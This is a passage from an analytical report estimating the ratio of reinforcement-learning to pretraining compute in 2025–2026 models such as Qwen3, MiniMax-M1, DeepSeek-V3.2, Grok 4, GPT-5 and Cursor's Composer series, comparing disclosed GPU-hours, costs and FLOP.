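or about 45% more than DeepSeek-V3 by the same rule. The large models then went through four stages of post-training.

The first stage was a cold start like R1's, with supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, wrote the candidate solutions, and the team discarded those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guessing. The team kept this stage short to teach the pattern of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

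The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems with checkable answers. The third was more SFT, which taught the model to answer either with or without long reasoning. The last was another round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, formatting answers and using tools.

Qwen used 3,995 problems for the second stage, compared with about 30,000 tasks for Tülu 3. The team chose problems that the model hadn't seen in the cold start, were as hard as possible but still learnable, and covered many subjects. Choosing for difficulty saves compute because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps.

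Even a small set of problems can take a lot of compute, since the model can attempt each one many times. Qwen says it used a large batch and many attempts per problem but gives neither number, though the step count allows a rough check. For this stage to reach 1% of pretraining compute, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the model would have had to process about 270 billion tokens, or 1.6 billion per step. That would be some 48,000 attempts per step even if every one ran to 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time for R1-Zero. If Qwen generated that many per step, averaging 10,000 tokens each, the stage would have used about 0.05% of pretraining compute. The reasoning stage therefore probably used well under 1% of pretraining FLOP. Qwen gives no step count for the later round of general reinforcement learning, so the total for reinforcement learning is unknown.

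That later round was instead meant to make the model more versatile. In tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, the last two stages together raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 73.0% to 85.0% but lowered the AIME score from 83.8% to 81.4%, a trade-off Qwen accepted.

### What distillation cost Qwen

Qwen trained its six smaller models in two steps instead of putting them through all four stages. It first fine-tuned them on answers from larger Qwen3 models, then applied on-policy distillation with one of the two largest models as the teacher. To test this choice, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first step and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems.

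| Qwen3-8B | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | not given | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% |
| With on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on all three tests while using a tenth of the GPU-hours. By Liu and colleagues' counting method, distillation takes 1.5 to 2 times as much compute per token for a student of this size, because it also runs the teacher. If GPU-hours roughly tracked FLOP, the distilled student must have learned from about a fifteenth as many tokens. It probably needed fewer because the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt.

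The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also says that distillation extended the range of problems the student could solve. It bases this on the share of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, which rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each gain is a single problem, and the claim is much less well supported than the tenfold saving.

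Even so, the 1,800 hours exclude the teacher's training. Distilling the 8-billion-parameter model took little compute because Qwen had already used reinforcement learning to train a larger one. This saves compute across a family of models, since one teacher can serve all the smaller members.

The 17,920 GPU-hours also give a rough ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute for a small model. Pretraining 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or between 1 and 1.6 million GPU-hours on H100s at 30–50% utilization. Qwen doesn't name the chip used in its comparison, but if it was also an H100, the reinforcement learning in this test took 1% to 2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining would, and the distillation 0.1% to 0.2%.

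### MiniMax-M1's rental bill

In June, the Chinese company MiniMax published the clearest account of a single run. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the full reinforcement learning of its reasoning model took three weeks on 512 H800 processors and would have cost $534,700 to rent. The two statements agree:

512 × 21 × 24 ≈ 258,000 GPU-hours

$534,700 / 258,000 ≈ $2.07 per GPU-hour

This is 1.75 times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to make R1, on the same type of chip.

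Turning the hours into FLOP requires a guess at utilization. With the 30% that Epoch AI assumed for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the result is

258,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is probably far too high, because the published figures for R1-Zero and Olmo 3 Think imply utilization of roughly 1% to 5%. At that utilization, M1's reinforcement learning would have used between 9 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²² FLOP.

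The pretraining compute is harder to estimate. MiniMax started from its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, and continued pretraining it on 7.5 trillion tokens, with 45.9 billion parameters active. That continuation alone took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning used roughly 0.5% to 2% as much compute.

DeepSeek's figures for the same chips allow an estimate of the ratio in GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens of pretraining. At that rate, adjusted for M1's larger number of active parameters, the 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning would equal 15% of that. This estimate leaves out the original training of MiniMax-Text-01, so the ratio to all of M1's pretraining must be lower. If the original run was as long as the continuation, the ratio would be about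 8%. It would also be lower if MiniMax pretrained less efficiently than DeepSeek.

MiniMax credits two technical choices for keeping the cost down. One was to use a less compute-intensive form of attention in seven of every eight blocks, so that generating 100,000 tokens takes about a quarter of the FLOP that R1 would need. This saving matters because MiniMax trained the model on attempts of up to 80,000 tokens.

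The other choice was a new training algorithm, CISPO. GRPO ignores a token in an update if its probability has already changed too much since the model generated it. MiniMax found that the ignored tokens were often words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but mark the points where the model reconsiders. CISPO keeps these tokens but limits their influence. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched the accuracy of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in half as many steps. A developer with a more efficient algorithm can therefore report a lower ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute even if its model learned just as much.

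### Kimi K2's missing amount

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. It has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot increased both the variety of reinforcement learning tasks and the training FLOP compared with k1.5. It doesn't give the reinforcement learning FLOP for either model, so the size of the increase can't be calculated.

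K2's reinforcement learning probably used a modest amount of compute relative to pretraining. K2 is not a long-reasoning model, and Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task during reinforcement learning and penalized attempts that exceeded it. In most of its evaluations, Moonshot capped answers at 8,192 tokens. If every training attempt had been that length, K2 would have needed about 14 million attempts for reinforcement learning to reach 1% of pretraining FLOP. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million. Moonshot could have generated 14 million, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

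A count of GPU-hours would also have left out some of the computing resources Moonshot used. For programming tasks, the company built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once and moved the heaviest environments to dedicated services to reduce the AI chips' idle time.

### Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November. In its section on costs, *Olmo 3* puts post-training at about nine days for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together. Morrison and colleagues published a far more useful breakdown in 2026, which gives the 9.1% ratio for RLVR.

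The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The team assigned 28 eight-GPU machines to reinforcement learning. On those machines, the 95,900 GPU-hours in that breakdown would take almost 18 days, twice the time given for all of post-training. The accounts must cover different runs or different numbers of machines, so a duration without a chip count is a poor basis for a ratio.

*Olmo 3* also explains why the compute used in a single run understates the total that this kind of training takes. The team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because theory offers little guidance on which will work, especially for reinforcement learning. Testing intermediate models also took a larger share of compute than in pretraining, since a reasoning model generates long answers to every test question.

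DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December and made the year's only direct statement of a ratio. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining in its introduction, and gives the same figure for the reinforcement learning budget in its discussion of results. DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours and doesn't list what the budget covers.

DeepSeek's 10% figure for post-training might include only the final model's own training, or also the training of the other models described here. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, programming agents and search agents. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning on all of these subjects together. DeepSeek also trained a variant,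 V3.2-Speciale, that reasons at greater length. Which models the figure includes probably matters more than the difference between "post-training" and "reinforcement learning". In Olmo 3 Think, RLVR took 84% of post-training GPU-hours, and a similar proportion here would turn 10% for post-training into 8.4% for reinforcement learning.

The pretraining cost also depends on which training stages are counted. V3.2 descends from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours. DeepSeek later trained the model on another 944 billion tokens to introduce sparse attention, in which each token draws on 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. Adding that training, at V3's rate of GPU-hours per token, and V3's original extension to long documents brings the total to about 2.95 million GPU-hours. Ten percent of the pretraining cost is therefore between 266,000 and 295,000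 GPU-hours, or $530,000 to $590,000 at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek uses.

"Cost" here most likely means chip time or money. If DeepSeek meant 10% of pretraining FLOP, and its chips were as underused as they were for R1-Zero, reinforcement learning would have taken roughly one to two times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, which would be odd to call 10% of the cost. At the same utilization, a ratio of just over 10% in GPU-hours could be as little as 0.5% to 1.3% in FLOP, though DeepSeek may have improved its utilization since R1.

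Some of the growth came from software engineering, which DeepSeek had largely left out of R1's reinforcement learning. For V3.2, DeepSeek built about 24,700 programming-agent tasks from real code repositories. It also built about 50,300 search tasks, 5,900 tasks that involve running code, and 4,400 tasks in synthetic environments.

DeepSeek also had to make longer training stable. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two programs can even send the same token to different experts, and the update then adjusts parameters that didn't produce the attempt. DeepSeek recorded which experts the model used during generation and forced the same choice in training. MiniMax had a related problem with M1, where a mismatch in numerical precision stopped the reward from rising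 until the team fixed it. In early 2025, buying more chip time would not have been enough to get proportionate results.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that performance improved consistently as the compute budget for reinforcement learning grew, and DeepSeek expects more compute to help further. The paper lists too little post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models trail closed ones. This is DeepSeek's own account and lacks a controlled comparison of budgets, but it shows that the company intended to use more compute for post-training.

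### The year's figures together

| Model | Date (2025) | Disclosed quantity | RL-to-pretraining ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | January | Method | – | Unknown |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | May | 3,995 problems and 170 steps for reasoning stage | Probably well under 1% in FLOP, reasoning stage only | Derived, with assumed attempt counts and lengths |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (test) | May | 17,920 GPU-hours | 1–2% in GPU-hours | Derived, assuming H100s |
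| MiniMax-M1 | June | 512 chips, three weeks, $534,700 | At most about 15% in GPU-hours | Derived, using DeepSeek-V3's pretraining speed |
| Kimi K2 | July | More training FLOP than k1.5 | – | Unknown |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | November | GPU-hours for each stage (published 2026) | 9.1% in GPU-hours, about 0.4% in FLOP | Derived |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December | Percentage of pretraining cost | Over 10%, probably in GPU-hours or dollars | Stated |

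In the three large runs with usable figures, open-weight developers were using roughly a tenth as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by the second half of 2025. None of the disclosed figures puts the two stages close to equal.

The table gives much weaker evidence about the rate of growth during the year. M1's ratio in June could have been as high as V3.2's in December. The developers also differ in size, which affects the ratio as much as their choices about reinforcement learning do. Olmo 3 Think used about a third fewer GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek used to make R1, but its ratio is higher because its pretraining took less than half as many GPU-hours as V3's.

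DeepSeek's own models make a better series because the developer and model size stay constant. V3.2 has 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, the same as V3 and R1, according to a DeepSeek model card (2026), which gives no training compute. The ratio rose from 0.2% for V3 to 5.5% for R1 and over 10% for V3.2. The last step took a little over ten months and raised the ratio by a factor of at least 1.8, possibly much more, since 10% is only a minimum. In dollars, that minimum is still hundreds of times less than the hundreds of millions that Amodei said companies were working towards.

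Some of the compute that developers used to improve reasoning counts as pretraining, which makes reinforcement learning's share look smaller. MiniMax continued M1's pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning material to 70%. Before post-training, Qwen trained its models on about 5 trillion tokens with extra science, programming and synthetic text.

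### Reasoning learned from other models

A ratio for one model can also leave out reinforcement learning that the developer applied to another model used to generate its training data. Qwen3's cold start used solutions from QwQ-32B. Moonshot used k1.5 and several in-house specialist models to generate candidate answers for K2's SFT. In both cases the company ran the earlier training itself, but an account of the new model's final run would exclude it.

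Developers can also collect worked solutions from a competitor's model, discard the incorrect ones and use the rest for SFT. Nvidia did this with DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did it with OpenAI's o3-mini. The method needs only the text of the solutions, and the training takes as little compute as DeepSeek's own SFT for R1 did. The compute for the reinforcement learning that made the solutions possible is counted only under the original developer, however many other companies benefit from it.

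On-policy distillation is harder with a competitor's model because it requires the teacher's probabilities, not just its text. A developer can compute these probabilities with its own models or with open weights, but a company that sells access to a closed model can withhold them. Qwen measured its tenfold saving with a Qwen teacher, so the figure doesn't directly apply to a developer that can only buy text from OpenAI or Anthropic.

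A developer that trains on another model's reasoning may still use a lot of reinforcement learning. Microsoft used only a tiny amount after supervised fine-tuning, but Nvidia started from R1's solutions and still used 140,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for all of R1. Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of performance with less reinforcement learning. The developer can then stop there or use as much as it would have without distillation to go further.

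The starting scores give some idea of how much reinforcement learning the earlier models can save. R1-Zero needed 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning to get from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Qwen3's largest model already scored 70.1% before its 170 steps, partly because it had been trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, so it started with most of the improvement that DeepSeek had to get from reinforcement learning. Distillation can't account for the whole difference, because the steps were probably not the same size and Qwen's base model had seen more mathematics in pretraining.

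## What closed developers said in 2025

The year's largest claim about reinforcement learning compute came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which publishes very little about its training. In July 2025 it launched its model Grok 4 with a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. MiniMax's figures from June had implied at most 15%. xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all closed developers, meaning they sell access to their leading models but keep the parameters private. All four talked publicly about scaling up training in 2025, but none gave the FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars that went into reinforcement learning for any named model.

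### xAI's chart for Grok 4

The chart was a slide near the start of the launch livestream. It showed pretraining compute in white and reinforcement learning compute in orange, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). In the chart, Grok 4 used as much pretraining compute as its predecessor, Grok 3, and about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, warned readers not to treat the plot as precise, partly because its vertical axis had no labels.

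The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), is less precise. It describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. This could mean that reinforcement learning used as much total compute as pretraining, or only that it ran on as many chips, perhaps for less time. The announcement also says the run used over ten times more compute "than had been used previously", but doesn't specify by whom. It credits new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in compute efficiency, so the tenfold increase may refer either to the operations the chips performed or to the number the older methods would have needed for the same result.

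xAI's presenters gave at least two more versions of the tenfold figure. R&D World, a trade magazine, names the speakers, and a machine transcript of the livestream, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), has their words at greater length.

Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said Grok 4 had ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any other model. He had little way of knowing this, because rivals kept their budgets secret. Musk said that training as a whole had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. Both Lambert and Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, understood the company to be making the narrowest version of the claim, which compares Grok 4's reinforcement learning only with Grok 3's.

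The chart fits a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but not in total training compute. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining and ten times as much as Grok 3's reinforcement learning, then Grok 3's used 10% of the same pretraining budget. Total compute would have risen from 1.1 to 2 times that budget, a factor of about 1.8. For the total to grow tenfold with pretraining unchanged, reinforcement learning would have needed ten times as much compute as pretraining, far more than the chart showed.

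The missing unit matters most, because if the two stages took equal chip time, reinforcement learning would have used far fewer operations. How many fewer depends on xAI's utilization, which is unknown, but three other sources of evidence give a range. When Epoch AI estimates training compute from H800 chip time, it assumes utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists xAI's prices as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written. Reading and writing a token take about the same number of operations, so if prices follow chip time, writing achieves a fifth of the utilization of reading. DeepSeek's accounts for V3 and R1-Zero point to an even larger gap.

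| Basis for comparing utilization | RL-to-pretraining ratio in FLOP, if GPU-hours were equal |
|---|---|
| Midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions | 50% |
| Grok 4's token prices | 20% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 | 5–13% |

The price comparison is crude because a company can set different margins on the two kinds of token, and because the updates in reinforcement learning run more efficiently than the generation. xAI's newer infrastructure may also have been much more efficient than DeepSeek's. Even so, if "equal" refers to chip time, reinforcement learning could easily have used only a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining.

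Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of that went to reinforcement learning, as the slide showed, xAI would have spent 123 million hours and $245 million on it. That is over 800 times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to make R1. It would also put xAI's spending on this stage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which Amodei had described as a goal six months earlier. The 123 million hours would take 26 days on 200,000 chips, and xAI had released Grok 3 in February, so it had both the hardware and the time.

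Equality more likely refers to chip time than to FLOP, because equality in FLOP would have been harder to reach. At a fifth of the utilization, reinforcement learning would have needed 615 million chip-hours, or 128 days on the entire cluster with nothing else running. That is almost all the time between the two launches.

These calculations show that the claim was feasible but don't confirm it. Epoch AI based its estimate on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it calls the company's statements "often vague". Its estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. Epoch AI elsewhere gives Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which over 246 million H100-hours implies 56% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be high for pretraining alone, and it is implausible if reinforcement learning took half the time. Either xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much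 of the work or one of the two estimates is inaccurate.

The slide is reasonable evidence that xAI had raised the chip time used for reinforcement learning to roughly the same order as that used for pretraining. It can't support a more exact ratio. DeepLearning.AI noted that xAI had published no model card or description of how it built Grok 4.

The claim is clearer about the kind of reinforcement learning used. xAI says it expanded its verifiable training data from mainly mathematics and coding to many more subjects. Lambert describes the training as large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, with tools such as web search built in. On the livestream, an xAI presenter called data a bottleneck. Each problem has to be hard for the model and come with a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and fewer problems qualify as the model improves.

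### OpenAI's sketch of the future

Two months before Grok 4, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts described a large reinforcement learning budget as something still to come. He was speaking at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which posted the talk as *9 Years to AGI?* (2025). One of his slides illustrated the training compute of a series of models. According to the Chinese transcript in Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), Roberts said that GPT-4o's compute was all pretraining, that o1 added some reinforcement learning and that o3 perhaps had a bit more. He said that at some later point there might be a lot of reinforcement learning, and that eventually it might dominate.

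Roberts compared this with a well-known slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that shows pretraining as a cake and reinforcement learning as a small cherry on top. He said OpenAI wanted to keep the cake the same size and crush it with a giant cherry. He called this a contrarian view but said the company meant it.

He also told the audience that the drawing was right in direction but only schematic, so it can't be used to measure a ratio. Roberts put o3, released only the month before, among the models with a modest amount of reinforcement learning. This suggests that in spring 2025 OpenAI was still using much less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The drawing is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI did later, because it showed an aim without a date or budget. Roberts didn't share the company's plans in the talk, joking that its communications team had blacked out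 that slide.

### Google and Anthropic

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on Google's first models with reasoning built in throughout, says that the company had "increased the training compute allocated to RL" since Gemini 1.5, but not by how much. Google reported that changes to the algorithm had made longer training more stable, and that the models had learned from more varied tasks, including ones with several steps and tools. It also reported that its chips spent 93.4% of their time computing during a training run, so a lack of records does not explain the missing figure for reinforcement learning compute.

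"Increased" is also hard to interpret because Gemini 1.5 dates from before reasoning models. Post-training then generally took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so it could have grown severalfold and still been a small fraction. Some of the added compute may also have gone to tasks without automatic checks, since *Gemini 2.5* mentions both verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards", in which another model produces the judgement.

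In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an outside analysis for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro had likely used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model launched. Reinforcement learning alone would have used even less. They thought Google had raised the amount for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, but that it remained small compared with other laboratories. For Alibaba's Qwen, they put the figure at around 5%. They gave no unit or calculation for either estimate.

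Ord was less sure that Google was so far behind. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not quite matched pretraining with reinforcement learning but were "probably not far off", which would put Google well above SemiAnalysis's estimate of under 5%. Ord was reasoning from published charts, mostly OpenAI's, and had no figure specific to Google, while SemiAnalysis specialises in industry reporting. Its estimate deserves somewhat more weight for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is weak evidence about what Google was training by October.

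Anthropic was vaguer than Google. Amodei had called the industry's spending on reinforcement learning small in his January essay. Later in the year, Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explained on a podcast why a lab might hold back before a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the remark and applies it to pretraining runs. The reasoning holds for any expensive run, but the remark includes no compute figure.

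Anthropic appears to have been investing heavily in reinforcement learning, though the evidence is indirect. Kourabi and Patel believe it was buying training environments from more than a dozen companies and was often a new supplier's first customer. Environments are the simulated websites, programs and code repositories in which a model practises. A developer can reuse one across many models and run it a thousand or a million times, so purchases show how seriously a company takes reinforcement learning but not how much compute it uses.

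### Why GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern by using less than GPT-4.5, despite being better at many tasks.

The argument starts from the low base of post-training. When pretraining takes 100 times as much compute, a developer can triple post-training for almost nothing, and Epoch AI judged that with the new reasoning methods this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. It estimated that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and keep the same performance. To illustrate, it used round figures:

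| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance, reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute rises from 1% to 10% in this example only because the pretraining run is smaller; post-training compute stays the same. A developer that moves to a smaller base model can therefore report a much higher ratio without doing any more reinforcement learning.

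The new post-training methods let OpenAI match GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself, or keep training a smaller model until it had used as much compute in total. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI couldn't yet scale post-training that far. Larger runs need many preliminary experiments, which take longer on a bigger model because each attempt in a training environment is slower. They also need good tasks, which people have to design and collect. OpenAI had little time for either, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this affected the decision.

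Epoch AI considers the conclusion very likely but the numbers rough. The tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The $200 million figure is a placeholder, and Epoch's notes suggest that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4's $500 million or so. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it is debatable whether that model's training should count too.

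Kourabi and Patel explain OpenAI's choice differently. They report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. They add that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems", which suggests that it kept using an old base model partly because it had trouble making a better one. Epoch AI emphasizes the better returns from post-training. Both explanations could be true, and either way OpenAI's extra compute went into post-training.

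### Whether these accounts conflict

A month before Grok 4's launch, Patel and AJ wrote that labs' spending on reinforcement learning was "generally small", especially relative to pretraining. They reproduced Roberts's slide with the caption "Where the labs want to go". They also estimated that reinforcement learning was using tens of thousands of GPUs that year, compared with the 200,000 in xAI's cluster.

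The general judgement and xAI's claim can both be true, because Patel and AJ were describing the industry before Grok 4 came out, and xAI presented that model as a tenfold departure from what came before. The forecast of tens of thousands of GPUs for the year is harder to reconcile with a run on all of Colossus. Either SemiAnalysis did not foresee xAI's run, or xAI used the whole cluster for only part of it.

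OpenAI's reinforcement learning budget is harder to estimate, because the claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 doesn't show that the budget was small. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining could spend another $20 million on reinforcement learning, equal to 100% of its pretraining cost, and still cost a fifth as much as GPT-4.5. To match GPT-4.5's total, OpenAI would have had to spend $182 million on post-training, nine times the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI's argument rules out spending that much, but it is compatible with almost any smaller amount.

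The shared base model allows a rough guess at GPT-5's ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Pretraining stayed fixed, so the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 also raised the ratio tenfold. Ord infers another tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, and o1 had needed about three times as many to match o3. OpenAI hasn't published o1's ratio, so the first row below starts from the low end of the estimate for R1-Zero in FLOP, and the second from a round figure that Ord uses as an example.

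| Assumed for o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |

The step to GPT-5 is the weakest, since better data or algorithms could also have reduced the number of tokens it needs. But the range shows that OpenAI could have reached xAI's ratio with far less reinforcement learning than xAI. Ord puts pretraining for models of o3's generation at around 10²⁵ FLOP. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was reinforcement learning, a tenth of that half would be 2.5 × 10²⁵, more than twice the pretraining compute of such a model. Ba's claim that xAI used ten times more reinforcement learning than any rival could then be true even if a rival's ratio was higher than xAI's.

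## Larger reinforcement learning runs and merged specialists in 2026

In February 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 1.5. The company used the same pretrained model as for Composer 1 but scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further. Post-training apparently took more compute than pretraining had, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026). Cursor's claim went further than any from 2025, when xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning and pretraining using about the same amount of compute.

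### Cursor's Composer models

Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, has the same twentyfold figure. If Composer 1.5's post-training used slightly more compute than pretraining, and nearly all of it was reinforcement learning, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used roughly 5% as much compute as pretraining. That is close to the 5.5% for DeepSeek's R1, and Cursor would have raised reinforcement learning to about the same compute as pretraining in one release.

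The claim is hard to convert into an amount. "More than pretraining" is only a minimum, and it covers all of post-training. It also lacks a unit, and as with Grok 4, the ratio could be far lower in FLOP than in chip time. Most importantly, the comparison depends on how much compute went into pretraining, since post-training can easily exceed a small pretraining run.

Cursor disclosed more about its next model, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pretraining it on a data mix dominated by code, added a short round of SFT, and then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of its own product. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real requests, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0%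 for Kimi K2.5.

The team says its reinforcement learning job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and that each cluster of test environments could hold hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. It also says no task appeared in training twice. But the team doesn't say how many GPU-hours or FLOP went to reinforcement learning, or how Cursor divided its compute between reinforcement learning and continued pretraining.

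The division matters because the two kinds of training support each other. Cursor continued the pretraining of a smaller Qwen model with three amounts of compute, then gave each version the same SFT and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. Rush presents this as one of the project's main findings in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from the extra pretraining.

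In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, again starting from Kimi K2.5. An article by Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the training company DataCamp that about 85% of the total compute behind the model came from Cursor's own post-training. If Moonshot's pretraining was the other 15%, the ratio is

85 / 15 ≈ 570%

This is the highest published figure for any large model, and it comes third-hand.

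### What to count as pretraining

Counting operations makes the 570% look doubtful. If a model has N active parameters, D pretraining tokens and T reinforcement learning tokens, the ratio in FLOP is at least

(8 × N × T) / (6 × N × D) ≈ 1.33 × T / D

The size of the model cancels out, so what matters is how many tokens it processed in each stage. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as *Kimi K2* reports, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images. Pretraining therefore took

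6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For reinforcement learning to match that, Composer would have had to generate and train on about 23 trillion tokens. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 460 million attempts, nearly 90 times as many as R1-Zero made. A ratio of 570% would take about 2.6 billion attempts.

Cursor's 85% is more plausible as a share of chip time. At DeepSeek-V3's pretraining speed, adjusted for K2.5's smaller number of active parameters, pretraining K2.5 would have taken about 4.7 million H800-hours. The 85% would then be about 27 million H800-hours, or $54 million at $2 per hour. That is still about 100 times the minimum implied by DeepSeek's "more than 10%" for V3.2.

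There is also a question of what the 85% contains. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe for Composer 2.5, including the continued pretraining on code. That stage is next-token prediction, so it belongs with pretraining, whoever paid for it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Cursor split its 85 units of compute evenly between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning:

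| Counted as reinforcement learning | Counted as pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cursor's training (85) | Moonshot's pretraining (15) | 567% |
| Half of Cursor's training (42.5) | Cursor's continued pretraining only (42.5) | 100% |
| Half of Cursor's training (42.5) | Moonshot's pretraining and Cursor's (57.5) | 74% |

All three ratios come from the same training run. Leaving out the 15 trillion tokens that turned K2 into K2.5 would nearly double the figure in the top row. The bottom row is the right one for comparisons with developers that pretrain their own models, because it includes all the next-token training behind the released model.

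A company that adapts someone else's model can reach a high ratio with a moderate budget, because it doesn't pay for most of the pretraining. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, so it may soon lose this advantage. It could then use far more compute for reinforcement learning than it did for Composer 2.5 and still report a lower ratio.

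### Two companies' reinforcement learning in one model

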